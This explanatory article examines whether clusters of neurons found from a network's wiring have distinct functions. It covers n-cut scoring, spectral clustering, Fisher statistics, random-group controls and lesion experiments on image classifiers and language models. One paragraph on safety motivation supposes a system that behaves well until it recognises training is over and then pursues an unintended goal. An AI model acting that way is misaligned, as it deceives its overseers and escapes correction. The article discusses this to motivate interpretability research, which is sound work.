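# Do clusters of neurons found from a network's wiring have distinct functions?

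## Clusters of neurons and what it means for one to have a function

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing elements called neurons. Engineers choose how many neurons there are and which ones pass numbers to which, but an automatic training procedure determines what each neuron computes. It adjusts the network example by example until most of the network's answers are right, without producing a description of what the network's parts do. One line of research tries to identify those parts from the wiring. It divides the neurons into clusters that connect strongly among themselves and weakly to the rest, then tests whether each cluster performs a distinct task. The founding experiments, from 2020 to 2022, mostly used small networks that classify images.

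### From a network to a graph

Neurons are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the first layer holds the input, with one neuron per pixel for example, and the last has one neuron per possible answer. The layers in between are called "hidden". Each neuron after the first layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights and adds up the results plus a constant (the bias). It then passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero, to produce its activation. The weights stay fixed after training, so a neuron's activation then depends only on the input. A convolutional network (CNN), the usual design for larger image tasks, slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. In the work on clusters, one channel counts as one neuron.

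*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a trained network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges of varying strength. Each neuron is a node, and edges join only neurons in adjacent layers. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. For two channels, it is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of filter that links them. The graph leaves out biases and the signs of weights, so a neuron that strongly excites its neighbour looks the same as one that strongly suppresses it.

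A graph can also be built from neurons' activations. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) run the network on a set of images and set the strength of the link between two neurons to the square of their Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently one activation rises or falls as the other rises. This graph is denser than the weight graph because it also links neurons in distant layers, but it requires data to build.

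### Scoring a division

The obvious way to divide a graph is to cut as little edge weight as possible. In practice this often just snips a single node off the rest, as von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, points out. The normalized cut, or n-cut, corrects for that by comparing what a group loses with what it has. Call the total edge weight at a neuron its degree, and the sum of degrees over a group X the group's volume, vol(X). Write W(X, X̄) for the edge weight running from X to everything outside it. Then, for a division into k groups,

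$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\overline{X_i})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the total cannot exceed k. Dividing it by k gives a readable quantity: the share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group, averaged over the groups. (Hod and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the sum, which halves every value.)

A network of six neurons illustrates the score. Neurons a1 and b1 are inputs, a2 and b2 are hidden neurons, and a3 and b3 are outputs. The weights from a1 to a2, from a2 to a3 and from b1 to b2 all have size 4, and the weight from b2 to b3 has size 2. The four connections between the a's and the b's (a1 to b2, b1 to a2, a2 to b3 and b2 to a3) have size 1. The a's have volume 20 and the b's have volume 16.

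| Division | Edge weight cut | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 against b1, b2, b3 | 4 | 4/20 + 4/16 = 0.45 |
| b3 against the other five | 3 | 3/3 + 3/33 = 1.09 |
| the two inputs against the other four | 10 | 10/10 + 10/26 = 1.38 |

Cutting off b3 alone removes the least weight, but its n-cut is more than twice that of the split into a's and b's, which has the lowest n-cut of any two-way split here. The bottom row shows why a layer never makes a good cluster on this measure. Neurons in the same layer have no edges to one another, so all their edges lead outside the layer.

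With hundreds of neurons nobody can try every division, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Write the edge strengths as a matrix A and the degrees as a diagonal matrix D, and form the graph Laplacian L = D − A.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹L with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix merely rescales; the eigenvalue is the factor.) Each one assigns a number to every neuron.
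3. Treat a neuron's k numbers as its coordinates in space.
4. Group nearby points with k-means, a standard algorithm that gathers points around k centres.

It is easiest to see why this works when the graph falls into k pieces with no edges between them. The eigenvectors in step 2 are then constant on each piece, so all the neurons in a piece land on the same spot. If weak edges join the pieces, the neurons in each piece still land close together. For the six neurons, the first eigenvector is constant, so it doesn't help separate them. The second, scaled so that b2 gets −1, is about 0.8 for each of the a's and −1.15, −1 and −0.72 for the b's, so its sign separates the two groups.

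The result is not guaranteed to be close to the best cut. Von Luxburg describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs on which a related algorithm cuts lengthwise through the rungs, even though a better division cuts only two edges. The lowest possible n-cut for a network may therefore be below the published one. The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters, k, beforehand. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12, and Hod and colleagues used 16 or 32.

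Other studies score divisions by Q, the "modularity" of network science. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, define it as

$$Q=\sum_i \left(e_{ii}-a_i^2\right)$$

where e_ii is the share of all edges that lie inside group i and a_i is the share of edge ends attached to it. The term a_i² is the share one would expect inside the group if edges fell without regard to groups. In the six-neuron network 14 of the 18 units of edge weight lie inside the two groups, or 0.78, against an expected 0.51, so Q is 0.27. Zero means no better than chance and 1 is the maximum; Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong communities usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Q has the convenience that an algorithm can search for the number of groups as well as their membership. The Louvain algorithm, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025)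 takes as its baseline for neural networks, does this by moving nodes between groups for as long as Q rises. But the number needs care. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns that the highest attainable Q tends to grow with the size of the network, and that random graphs can reach very high values through fluctuations alone.

### How clustered trained networks are

The same worry about chance applies to n-cut, since any uneven set of weights will produce some clusters. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within every layer. Their MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and were trained to recognise handwritten digits, then pruned by deleting 90 per cent of the weights. The average n-cut was 8.88, against 9.18 for the shuffled copies and 10.2 to 10.4 for networks before training, and each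 of the five networks scored below all 50 of its shuffles. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. Learning seems to matter, since MLPs that memorised a small set of random images were more clusterable than their shuffles, while those trained on a set too large to memorise were not. However, small CNNs were less clusterable than their shuffles after pruning, and so were MLPs trained with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The effect is also modest where it does appear. An n-cut of 8.88 over 12 clusters means that about 74 per cent of a typical cluster's edge weight leads out of it, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the preprint that this work grew out of, calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute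 sense".

### Three claims in one word

That preprint uses "clusterable" and "modular" more or less interchangeably, a common habit that obscures the difference between three claims. Calling a group of neurons a module may mean that the group is densely connected inside and sparsely connected to the rest of the network, that the network depends on the group, or that the group does one identifiable job. The n-cut is evidence only about the first claim.

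None of these three properties guarantees the others. A tightly wired cluster may produce only output that later layers don't use or that another cluster also supplies. A group that carries most of the network's information will matter a great deal even if it has no identifiable job. Neurons that share a job need not be strongly connected to each other. Most tests examine a subcluster, the part of a cluster that lies in a single layer. In a weight graph, the neurons in a subcluster have no edges between them and are grouped together because they share neighbours in the layers before and after.

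Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, splits modularity into structural separation and functional specialization. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that increasing structural separation by forcing weights to concentrate inside modules reduced accuracy and still did not give the modules meaningful roles.

Hod and colleagues explain function through an ideal case. In a perfectly modular network, each sub-task would be necessary for good performance, and a single group of neurons would carry it out and do nothing else. Suppose a network sees two handwritten digits side by side and must give the last digit of their sum. Ideally, one group of neurons would read the left digit and another the right. Removing the first group would wreck the network's accuracy, because the answer depends on the left digit and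 no other neurons can read it. Every neuron in that group would also respond to the left half of the picture and ignore the right.

These two consequences are things a computer can measure, whereas deciding whether a group performs a comprehensible sub-task takes a human judge. Hod and colleagues use them as proxies:

- *Importance* is the drop in accuracy when one disables a group by setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero. It follows from the sub-task being necessary and located in one group only.
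- *Coherence* is the degree to which the neurons of a group respond to the same features of the input, or matter for the same classes. It follows from the group having a single sub-task. Hod and colleagues measure it in several ways, among them how strongly one artificial image can excite the whole group at once, and how unevenly the damage from disabling the group falls across classes.

Neither number means much alone, which is why they set each subcluster against randomly chosen neurons, equal in number and from the same layer.

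Hod and colleagues trained MLPs on the two-digit task and mapped which pixels each first-layer cluster responded to. Almost every cluster favoured one half of the image, and more clearly than random groups did. This is an easy case, because the task was designed to split into halves and the first layer receives the pixels directly.

A perfect module would be important and coherent, but these properties don't prove that a group is a perfect module. A group can be important because it performs three jobs, or coherent because it consists of near-copies of one detector. Hod and colleagues discuss the case of near-copies, since clustering tends to put redundant neurons together. The measures can also miss a real function. If two groups both read the left digit, disabling only one may not hurt the network's performance. Hod and colleagues therefore present the measures as a way to screen for groups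 worth studying. The measures do not identify a group's sub-task. A group's "job" can also mean either what drives the group or what the group affects, and Lange (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found that the two give quite different clusters.

### Why safety researchers want parts

Filan is motivated by a problem called goal misgeneralization. Two networks can behave identically throughout training and still pursue different goals once circumstances change. In a mild case, an agent that learned to fetch an object from the same place every time still goes there after the object has been moved. In a severe case, a system performs well until it recognises that training is over, then pursues a goal its makers never intended. Because such networks behave the same during training, the evidence to tell them apart would have to come from inside them. But large networks have up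 to trillions of weights, too many to inspect one at a time.

Most methods for interpreting networks record activations, so what they reveal depends on the inputs someone thought to try. The weights are the same whatever the input. If clusters found from the weights showed where the functional parts were, an inspector could study the network part by part, much as a programmer reads one routine at a time, without running it on every situation it might meet. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly compares analysis from weights alone to reading a program. However, while finding the clusters requires no data, measuring their importance requires a test set. The advantage therefore survives only if wiring predicts function reliably enough that one need not check every cluster by experiment. The field also has not settled on clusters, or anything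 else, as the right unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists how to carve networks "at their joints" as an unsolved question.

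## Comparing a cluster with random groups of neurons

Disabling almost any large group of neurons will hurt a network, so Hod and colleagues based their 2021 study (revised in 2022) on comparing clusters with random groups of neurons.

### From a network to a percentile

They applied it to image classifiers of three sizes:

| Network | Images | Copies | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with four hidden layers of 256 neurons | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5 | 16 |
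| Small CNN with three convolutional layers of 64 channels | MNIST | 5 | 16 |
| VGG-style CNN with 13 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 5 | 16 |
| VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 1 each | 32 |

They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks themselves and downloaded the ImageNet ones ready-made. Each network then went through the same steps:

1. Cluster the neurons, using a graph built either from weights or from correlated activations. Do this once for the whole network and once layer by layer, where each layer's graph includes only that layer and its neighbours. This gives four clusterings per network.
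2. Split every cluster by layer into subclusters, and drop any subcluster that has only one neuron or fills its layer.
3. For each subcluster, draw 19 random control groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer.
4. Measure the subcluster and its controls in the same way. There are two lesion measures (the overall drop in accuracy and how unevenly it falls across classes) and two based on artificial images (how strongly one image can excite the group and how confidently the network classifies that image).
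5. Turn the subcluster's rank among its controls into a percentile.
6. Combine the percentiles of all the subclusters in a network into one score, and correct for the number of tests.

For step 5, count the control groups that scored higher than the subcluster, add a half and divide by 20. A subcluster that beats all 19 controls gets 0.025, and one that loses to all 19 gets 0.975. Low percentiles always mean more importance or coherence. (If a low raw value is the sign of coherence, the count runs the other way.)

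### The Fisher statistic

Hod and colleagues combine the percentiles p₁ to pₙ of a network's n subclusters with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling separate tests:

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

The logarithm gives low percentiles the most weight. A subcluster that ranks ahead of all its controls adds 3.69 to the sum, one that ranks in the middle adds about 0.7, and one that ranks behind all of them adds 0.03.

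If a percentile could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the average of −ln p would be exactly 1. With 19 controls, however, only 20 values are possible, and their average is slightly lower:

$$-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\ln\frac{2k-1}{40}\approx 0.98$$

The shortfall arises because each value is the midpoint of an interval 0.05 wide. The curve of −ln p bends upwards, so its height at the midpoint is less than its average over the interval. The gap is largest where the curve is steepest. Between 0 and 0.05 the average is 4.00, but the value at 0.025 is 3.69, and this interval accounts for about nine-tenths of the shortfall.

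Statisticians call a percentile centred in this way a mid-p-value. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson, 2015) proves that Fisher's method is conservative with mid-p-values once there are enough tests, provided that the tests are independent and alike. Tests on subclusters aren't quite independent, because each neuron can belong to only one subcluster in its layer.

Hod and colleagues get a p-value by multiplying F by 2n and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The p-value therefore depends on the number of subclusters, n, as well as on how much they differ from random groups of neurons. An F of 1.3 gives a p-value of about 0.10 with 20 subclusters and about 0.00005 with 200.

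Where there were five copies of a network, they averaged the five p-values and calculated how often five random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average that low. This keeps one unusual copy from deciding the result. They then had 80 p-values, one for each combination of network, clustering and measure, so about four would fall below 0.05 by luck even if clustering found nothing. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction accounts for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its position divided by 80. That p-value and all those before it count as significant, and on average no more than 5 per cent of the significant results should be false. The cut-off was 0.025, and 40 of the 80 tests passed.

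Very different patterns of results can produce similar significant scores. Suppose that half of a network's subclusters beat all 19 controls and the other half lose to all 19. The average percentile is 0.5, as expected by chance, but the Fisher statistic, F, is (3.69 + 0.03)/2, or about 1.86. This is close to the 1.74 for a network in which every subcluster beats 16 of its 19 controls. If only 12 per cent of subclusters beat all their controls and the rest behave like random groups, F is still about 1.3.

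It can also miss a small advantage that every subcluster shares. If each subcluster beats 12 of its 19 controls, all the percentiles are 0.375 and F is 0.98, the chance value. A test on the average percentile would detect this advantage. The probability that 100 independent subclusters would average 0.375 or less by chance is below 0.0001, according to a bound that Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues derive. But that test would detect nothing in the half-and-half network.

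### Some clusters and the typical cluster

Percentiles record only rank, so Hod and colleagues also report an effect measure, which compares sizes. If x is a subcluster's value and m is the mean of its control groups, the subcluster scores

$$\frac{2x}{x+m}$$

and the network's score is the average over subclusters. They preferred this to the plain ratio x/m because m can be zero. They also set x to zero if it is negative, as happens when a lesion improves accuracy. A subcluster that equals its controls scores 1, one with three times their average scores 1.5, and no subcluster can exceed 2. One spectacular subcluster therefore can't carry the average. Close to 1, the distance from 1 is about half the relative difference, so 1.05 means roughly 10 per cent more than the controls.

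Filan, restating the study in his thesis, reads an average effect measure above 1 as a sign that subclusters beat random groups and an average below 1 as a sign that they don't. However, the formula biases the average downward, because a value above m raises the score less than an equally distant value below m lowers it. For example, two subclusters with values of 0.5m and 1.5m average m, the same as the controls, but their scores are 0.67 and 1.2, which average 0.93. Subclusters no different from random groups should therefore average slightly below 1, so an average clearly above 1 is stronger evidence than it would be if the expected average were 1.

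The two measures often lead to different conclusions. When Hod and colleagues clustered the CIFAR-10 networks as a whole by their weights, the Fisher statistic for importance was 1.50 and the effect measure was 0.68. The high Fisher statistic suggests that more clusters rank near the top of their comparisons than chance would predict. Only the effect measure describes the typical cluster, and here it gives no evidence that the typical cluster is more important than a random group. Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive because they want to know whether clustering finds any specialized groups. That is reasonable for a screening tool, but it doesn't justify assuming that a particular cluster has a function.

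A workshop version of the study, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Filan later said that clustering finds important and coherent groups, "although not all groups of neurons found are so", which is closer to the statistics.

A high Fisher statistic also does not show which subclusters are special. A random group has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 others, so a percentile of 0.025 is weak evidence that a particular subcluster is special. Identifying one subcluster out of 100 at the usual 5 per cent level, after correcting for 100 comparisons, would require at least 1,999 control groups for that subcluster.

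### What the control leaves unmatched

Matching the random groups to the cluster in size and layer rules out two explanations for a difference, because removing more neurons tends to do more damage and layers at different depths have different functions. But a clustering algorithm also puts similar neurons together, while random groups are mixed, and the clustered neurons may be similar in ways unrelated to any shared function.

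In a hypothetical layer of 64 neurons, 32 strong neurons each add one point of accuracy and 32 weak ones add nothing. An algorithm sorts them by strength into eight groups of eight. Removing a strong group lowers accuracy by eight points, removing a weak group doesn't change it, and removing eight random neurons lowers it by about four. The drop is therefore larger than in nearly all the random controls for four of the groups, and smaller than in nearly all of them for the other four. The Fisher statistic comes to about 1.86 and the effect measure to about 0.67, although no group has a task of its own. The CIFAR-10 result above, 1.50 and 0.68, follows the same pattern. Clustering may have merely sorted the neurons in those networks by strength, and a control matched only on size and layer cannot rule this out.

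Total weight is an obvious candidate for such sorting, since the algorithm works from the weights and a lesion sets them to zero. But Filan points out that in networks that replace negative sums with zero, one can multiply everything that feeds into a neuron by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing what the network computes. Raw weight is therefore partly arbitrary. The size of a neuron's incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weights would be a better quantity to match, because this rescaling doesn't change it.

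The random groups aren't matched to the cluster on activity either. This matters most for the measure of how strongly one image can excite a group, which adds up the sizes of activations, so neurons that are usually very active have an advantage. For lesions, activity is a poor measure of how much the model depends on a neuron. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked the neurons of 17 language models both by how strongly they fired for a language and by an estimate of how much changing them would alter the model's errors. The two rankings differed, because a neuron can be very active without the model depending on it. The choice of ranking affected which language the analysis could localize and how cleanly.

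Clusters also differ from random groups in redundancy. If a cluster consists of neurons that are near-copies of each other, lesioning it removes all the copies, whereas lesioning a random group of the same size usually leaves some of them working.

A stricter control would draw groups from the same layer with a similar spread of rescaled weight and activity, and with activations as strongly correlated with one another as those in the subcluster. It could also match the damage caused by removing each neuron alone, to test whether the neurons matter more together than their separate effects suggest. Each added match narrows the question, though, and only the subcluster itself would match on every property.

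Another approach is to randomize the network and repeat the whole analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends null models that keep a network's architecture but disrupt its computation, for example by randomizing its weights. If k of B such models do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Automated scores for how easy those features are to explain were surprisingly similar for trained language models and models with random weights. The scores may have reflected properties of the text or the architecture. Coherence scores for clusters could have the same weakness, which is a good reason to compare clusters with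 random groups of neurons.

This approach does not apply directly to lesions, because an untrained classifier has almost no accuracy to lose. One could instead randomly rearrange the graph's edges while preserving each neuron's total edge weight, cluster the rearranged graph, and lesion the resulting groups in the original trained network. Those groups would also reflect any tendency of the algorithm to sort neurons by weight. If lesioning the real clusters still had distinctive effects, the difference would have to come from which neurons connect to which.

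### How much depends on the random group

Studies of language models since 2024 have used random sets of equal size as controls, and their results depend heavily on the details of the test. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models. A circuit is a set of connections that supposedly carries out a particular task, such as working out who received the apple in a sentence about two people. They disabled each circuit in turn, and it passed if this was significantly more harmful than disabling 90 per cent of random circuits of the same size.

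All four circuits passed when the random circuits contained only connections from outside the tested circuit. When the random circuits came from the whole model, the circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions failed. Such random circuits can include some of the tested circuit's own connections, which makes them harder to outperform. Hod and colleagues drew their control groups from the whole layer, so these can also include neurons from the tested subcluster. A subcluster that takes up half its layer will share about half its neurons with each control, so the comparison is less sensitive for large subclusters.

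The results also depended on how Shi and colleagues disabled a circuit. When they replaced activations with values from a slightly altered sentence, disabling the entire model did less harm in two cases than disabling the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. They concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, and they also ran the reverse test, which keeps the circuit and disables everything else. They compared the circuits with random circuits of various sizes, and two of the four reproduced the full model's behaviour better than random circuits 90 per cent the size of the model. A similar test for clusters would measure how many random neurons it takes to match a cluster's effect, which is easier to interpret than a percentile.

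Other studies change what the random group has in common with the target. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) lesioned the 1 per cent of units its selection method ranked highest for a task and compared them with 15 random draws and with the least active 1 per cent. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) spread its lesions proportionally across layers and components, so that damage to one critical layer could not explain the result.

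How concentrated a lesion is can make a large difference to its effect. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), the small language model Gemma-3-1B lost 3.8 million weights of one type, which help it decide which earlier words to attend to. Its average response length fell from 27.4 to 2.9. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights left it at 27.3. The targeted lesion was more concentrated, though, because it removed a whole component in each affected layer, while the random one scattered the damage.

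Sometimes a random group does as well as the chosen one. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed units in models that process both pictures and text, and compared the models' naming errors with those of people who have aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. The errors matched the patients' equally well in aggregate whether the lesioned units were ones a localizer had picked out as relevant or a random set of the same size, so the match is not evidence that the localizer had found special units. The comparison did not test whether the two kinds of lesion produced the same errors for individual patients.

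## Removing a cluster to see what the network loses

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the 2020 preprint, reports the founding lesion experiment on clusters. The researchers used one MLP trained to sort Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, into ten classes. Networks trained in the same way classify about 87 per cent of test images correctly. The researchers divided the network into ten clusters by its weights, which gave 24 subclusters in the hidden layers, and disabled each subcluster in turn by setting all the weights into its neurons to zero. They called a subcluster important if it contained at least 5 per cent of its layer's neurons and removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of 100 random groups of the same size did.

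Nine of the 24 subclusters met that standard. The most damaging one to remove held a quarter of the first layer's neurons. Removing it lowered performance by 18.7 points, while removing random groups of the same size lowered it by 0.4 points on average. Removing each of five other subclusters lowered performance more than removing any of the random groups did, but by less than a point.

Part of that contrast may come from training the network with dropout, which switches off neurons at random (here half of them at a time) so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The network was therefore trained under conditions close to losing a random quarter of a layer, but not to losing a quarter made up of neurons with similar connections. This difference would make clusters look important next to random groups even if they had no distinct function.

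### Lesions in pairs

The researchers also removed important subclusters two at a time, always from different layers, to find out which ones depend on each other. If ℓ(X) is the accuracy lost by removing X, the extra cost of removing Y from a network that has already lost X is

$$\delta(Y,X)=\ell(X\cup Y)-\ell(X)$$

Y remains important given X if this extra damage is above one point and if removing X and Y does more damage than removing X with any of 50 random groups the size of Y. If a later subcluster stops being important once an earlier one is removed, the preprint infers that everything useful the later one receives comes from the earlier one. If the earlier one stops being important once the later one is removed, the preprint infers that the earlier one sends all its information to the later one.

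The table gives five of the 28 pairs. The label 1-5 means the part of cluster 5 in layer 1, and all losses are in percentage points.

| Pair | Loss from each alone | Sum | Loss from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-5 and 2-2 | 10.2 and 3.5 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| 2-2 and 4-2 | 3.5 and 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1-0 and 2-2 | 5.5 and 3.5 | 9.0 | 20.1 |
| 3-2 and 4-2 | 4.3 and 2.8 | 7.1 | 24.2 |
| 1-3 and 3-8 | 18.7 and 1.3 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

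The first row fits the preprint's reasoning well. Once 1-5 is removed, removing 2-2 causes almost no further loss, as one would expect if 2-2 mainly processes what 1-5 supplies.

The reasoning is much weaker for 3-2 and 4-2. By the preprint's rule, 4-2 stops being important once 3-2 has been removed, but only because removing at least one random group from layer 4 then does as much damage as removing 4-2. Removing 4-2 still causes a further drop of 20 points. This suggests that the network is so weakened that almost any further loss harms it, and does not show that 4-2 no longer had a function. The same problem affects the pairs 2-2 with 3-2 and 2-2 with 4-2. These three pairs are the basis for the preprint's remark that the parts of cluster 2 seem to send information to each other, as the parts of a real module should.

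### Accuracy loss in five kinds of network

Hod and colleagues repeated the single lesions on many more networks. The table shows the range of results across the four ways they clustered each network. The Fisher statistic is above 0.98 when unusually many subclusters rank near the top of their comparisons, and the effect measure is above 1 when the typical subcluster scores higher than its controls.

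| Network | Accuracy loss: Fisher | Accuracy loss: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.91–1.03 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.70–0.94 | 0.53–0.64 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.97–2.12 | 0.41–0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.49–0.70 | 0.79–0.88 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–1.13 | 0.96–0.98 |

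For accuracy loss, 19 of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. The exception is a statistic of 1.10, for the small CNN clustered layer by layer from its weights. Clustering finds more highly damaging groups than chance would in every kind of network tested. But only seven of the 20 effect measures are above 1, five of them by more than two standard errors. Four of those five come from the single VGG-16 network. The highest value for VGG-16, 1.21, means that removing the cluster does about 50 per cent more damage than removing a random group, far less than the fifty-fold difference in the first layer of the 2020 network.

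The lowest effect measure for accuracy loss, 0.682, comes from clustering the whole CIFAR-10 network by its weights, although the Fisher statistic there is 1.50. The effect measure would have this value if every subcluster did about half as much damage as a random group of neurons. Someone who chose a cluster to study before lesioning any of them would probably have chosen one that mattered less than a random group. With eight clusters instead of 16, the Fisher statistic rises to 1.85 and the effect measure to 0.91, which is within one standard error of 1.

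Hod and colleagues expected clusters based on weights to be worse than those based on activations, because clustering by weights uses no data, but they found no clear difference. In VGG-16 and the MLP, the groups whose removal did the most damage came from clustering by weights, while in the small CNN they came from clustering by activations.

### Whether the damage falls on particular classes

Hod and colleagues also calculated the drop in accuracy for each class separately, because the overall drop does not show what the network can no longer do. They then calculated the class range, which is the largest drop minus the smallest. Suppose that removing one group of neurons lowers accuracy by 30 points on pictures of dogs and has no effect on the other nine classes, while removing another group lowers it by 3 points on every class. Overall accuracy falls by 3 points in both cases, but the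 class range is 30 for the first group and zero for the second.

All 20 effect measures for class range are below 1, from 0.41 to 0.98. This means that, on average, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across the classes than removing random neurons did.

Some of these low values are hard to interpret, because a lesion that does almost no damage has a small class range whatever the neurons do. This probably explains much of the lowest value, 0.41, which comes from the CIFAR-10 clustering whose typical subcluster did so little harm. It cannot explain the low values for VGG-16, where clusters did more damage overall than random groups but still had smaller class ranges. The Fisher statistic there falls as low as 0.49, about what one would get if every subcluster had a smaller class range than 12 of its 19 controls. However, the class range is a crude measure of how evenly damage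 falls across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because it depends on only the two most extreme.

These results count against the idea that the typical cluster detects one class, such as dogs, or a set of classes, such as animals, because either would produce a large range. The typical cluster could still detect something useful for every class, such as edges or the boundary between an object and its background. A minority of clusters may well be class-specific in the CIFAR-10 networks that Hod and colleagues clustered by weights, since the Fisher statistics for class range were significant both for the whole network (2.12) and layer by layer (1.27).

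### Lesions on a system whose workings are known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what lesions can reveal by trying them on a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. In a simulation, they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. At most 385 transistors, then, mattered for some games but not others.

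A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, which that game happens to use while starting up and the other two games don't. A fourth game might use it too. It would still be natural to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", and Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". Removing the transistor correctly shows when it is necessary, but shows very little about what it does.

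Image classes play roughly the same role for a classifier as the games do for the processor. Nobody designed the classes to isolate one step of the network's computation, so a cluster whose removal harms only the recognition of dogs may detect fur. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also grant that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, although they would not call the result understanding. A good cluster should be more like a section of a chip than a transistor, so removing single transistors is a harsher test of the method than removing clusters.

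A similar problem arises when removing large components of language models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components that five models relied on for each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For most tasks, removing these components did more harm than removing random ones of the same number and type. But removing the components chosen for a task lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those chosen for other tasks, or 5.4 points more with a second way of choosing components. The components were important because nearly all the tasks depended on them. When Li and Subramani chose individual neurons instead, the harm from removing them was much more specific to the task, but few of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. Comparison with a random control group can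 therefore show that a cluster matters, but showing that it matters for one function in particular also requires comparing the effects of its removal on different functions.

### What to put in place of the removed part

Setting a neuron to zero can harm the network even if the neuron carried no information. For example, a neuron's activation might always be between 4 and 6, and a neuron in the next layer might subtract 5 from it. During training, the result is always between −1 and 1. Setting the first neuron to zero makes the result −5, which the later layers never learned to handle. Some of the damage then comes from this unfamiliar value rather than from missing information.

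One remedy is mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, explains the difference by splitting a component's output on input x into two parts:

$$h(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$$

Here μ is the average and δ(x) is the variation around it. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example above, mean ablation would set the first neuron to about 5, so the second would receive about zero, which is an ordinary value. A third method, resampling, copies the activation from a different input. If all the values for a group of neurons come from the same input, resampling also avoids combinations that never occur in the network. For example, mean ablation would make two neurons that are never active together both half active.

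The choice between zeroing units and setting them to their average activation matters more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) lesioned the 1 per cent of units most involved in judging grammar and compared the damage from zeroing with the damage from mean ablation. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. The five models with high correlations have average activations very close to zero, so both methods insert nearly the same value. In GPT-2 the averages are often well away from zero.

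Image classifiers like those of Hod and colleagues should behave more like GPT-2. Their neurons replace negative sums with zero, so any neuron that is ever active has an average above zero. Zeroing the random control groups disrupts the network in the same way, so comparing clusters with them removes some of the problem, but not all of it if clustering gathers neurons with unusually high averages. Hod and colleagues only used zeroing, so nobody knows how many of their important clusters would still be important under mean ablation.

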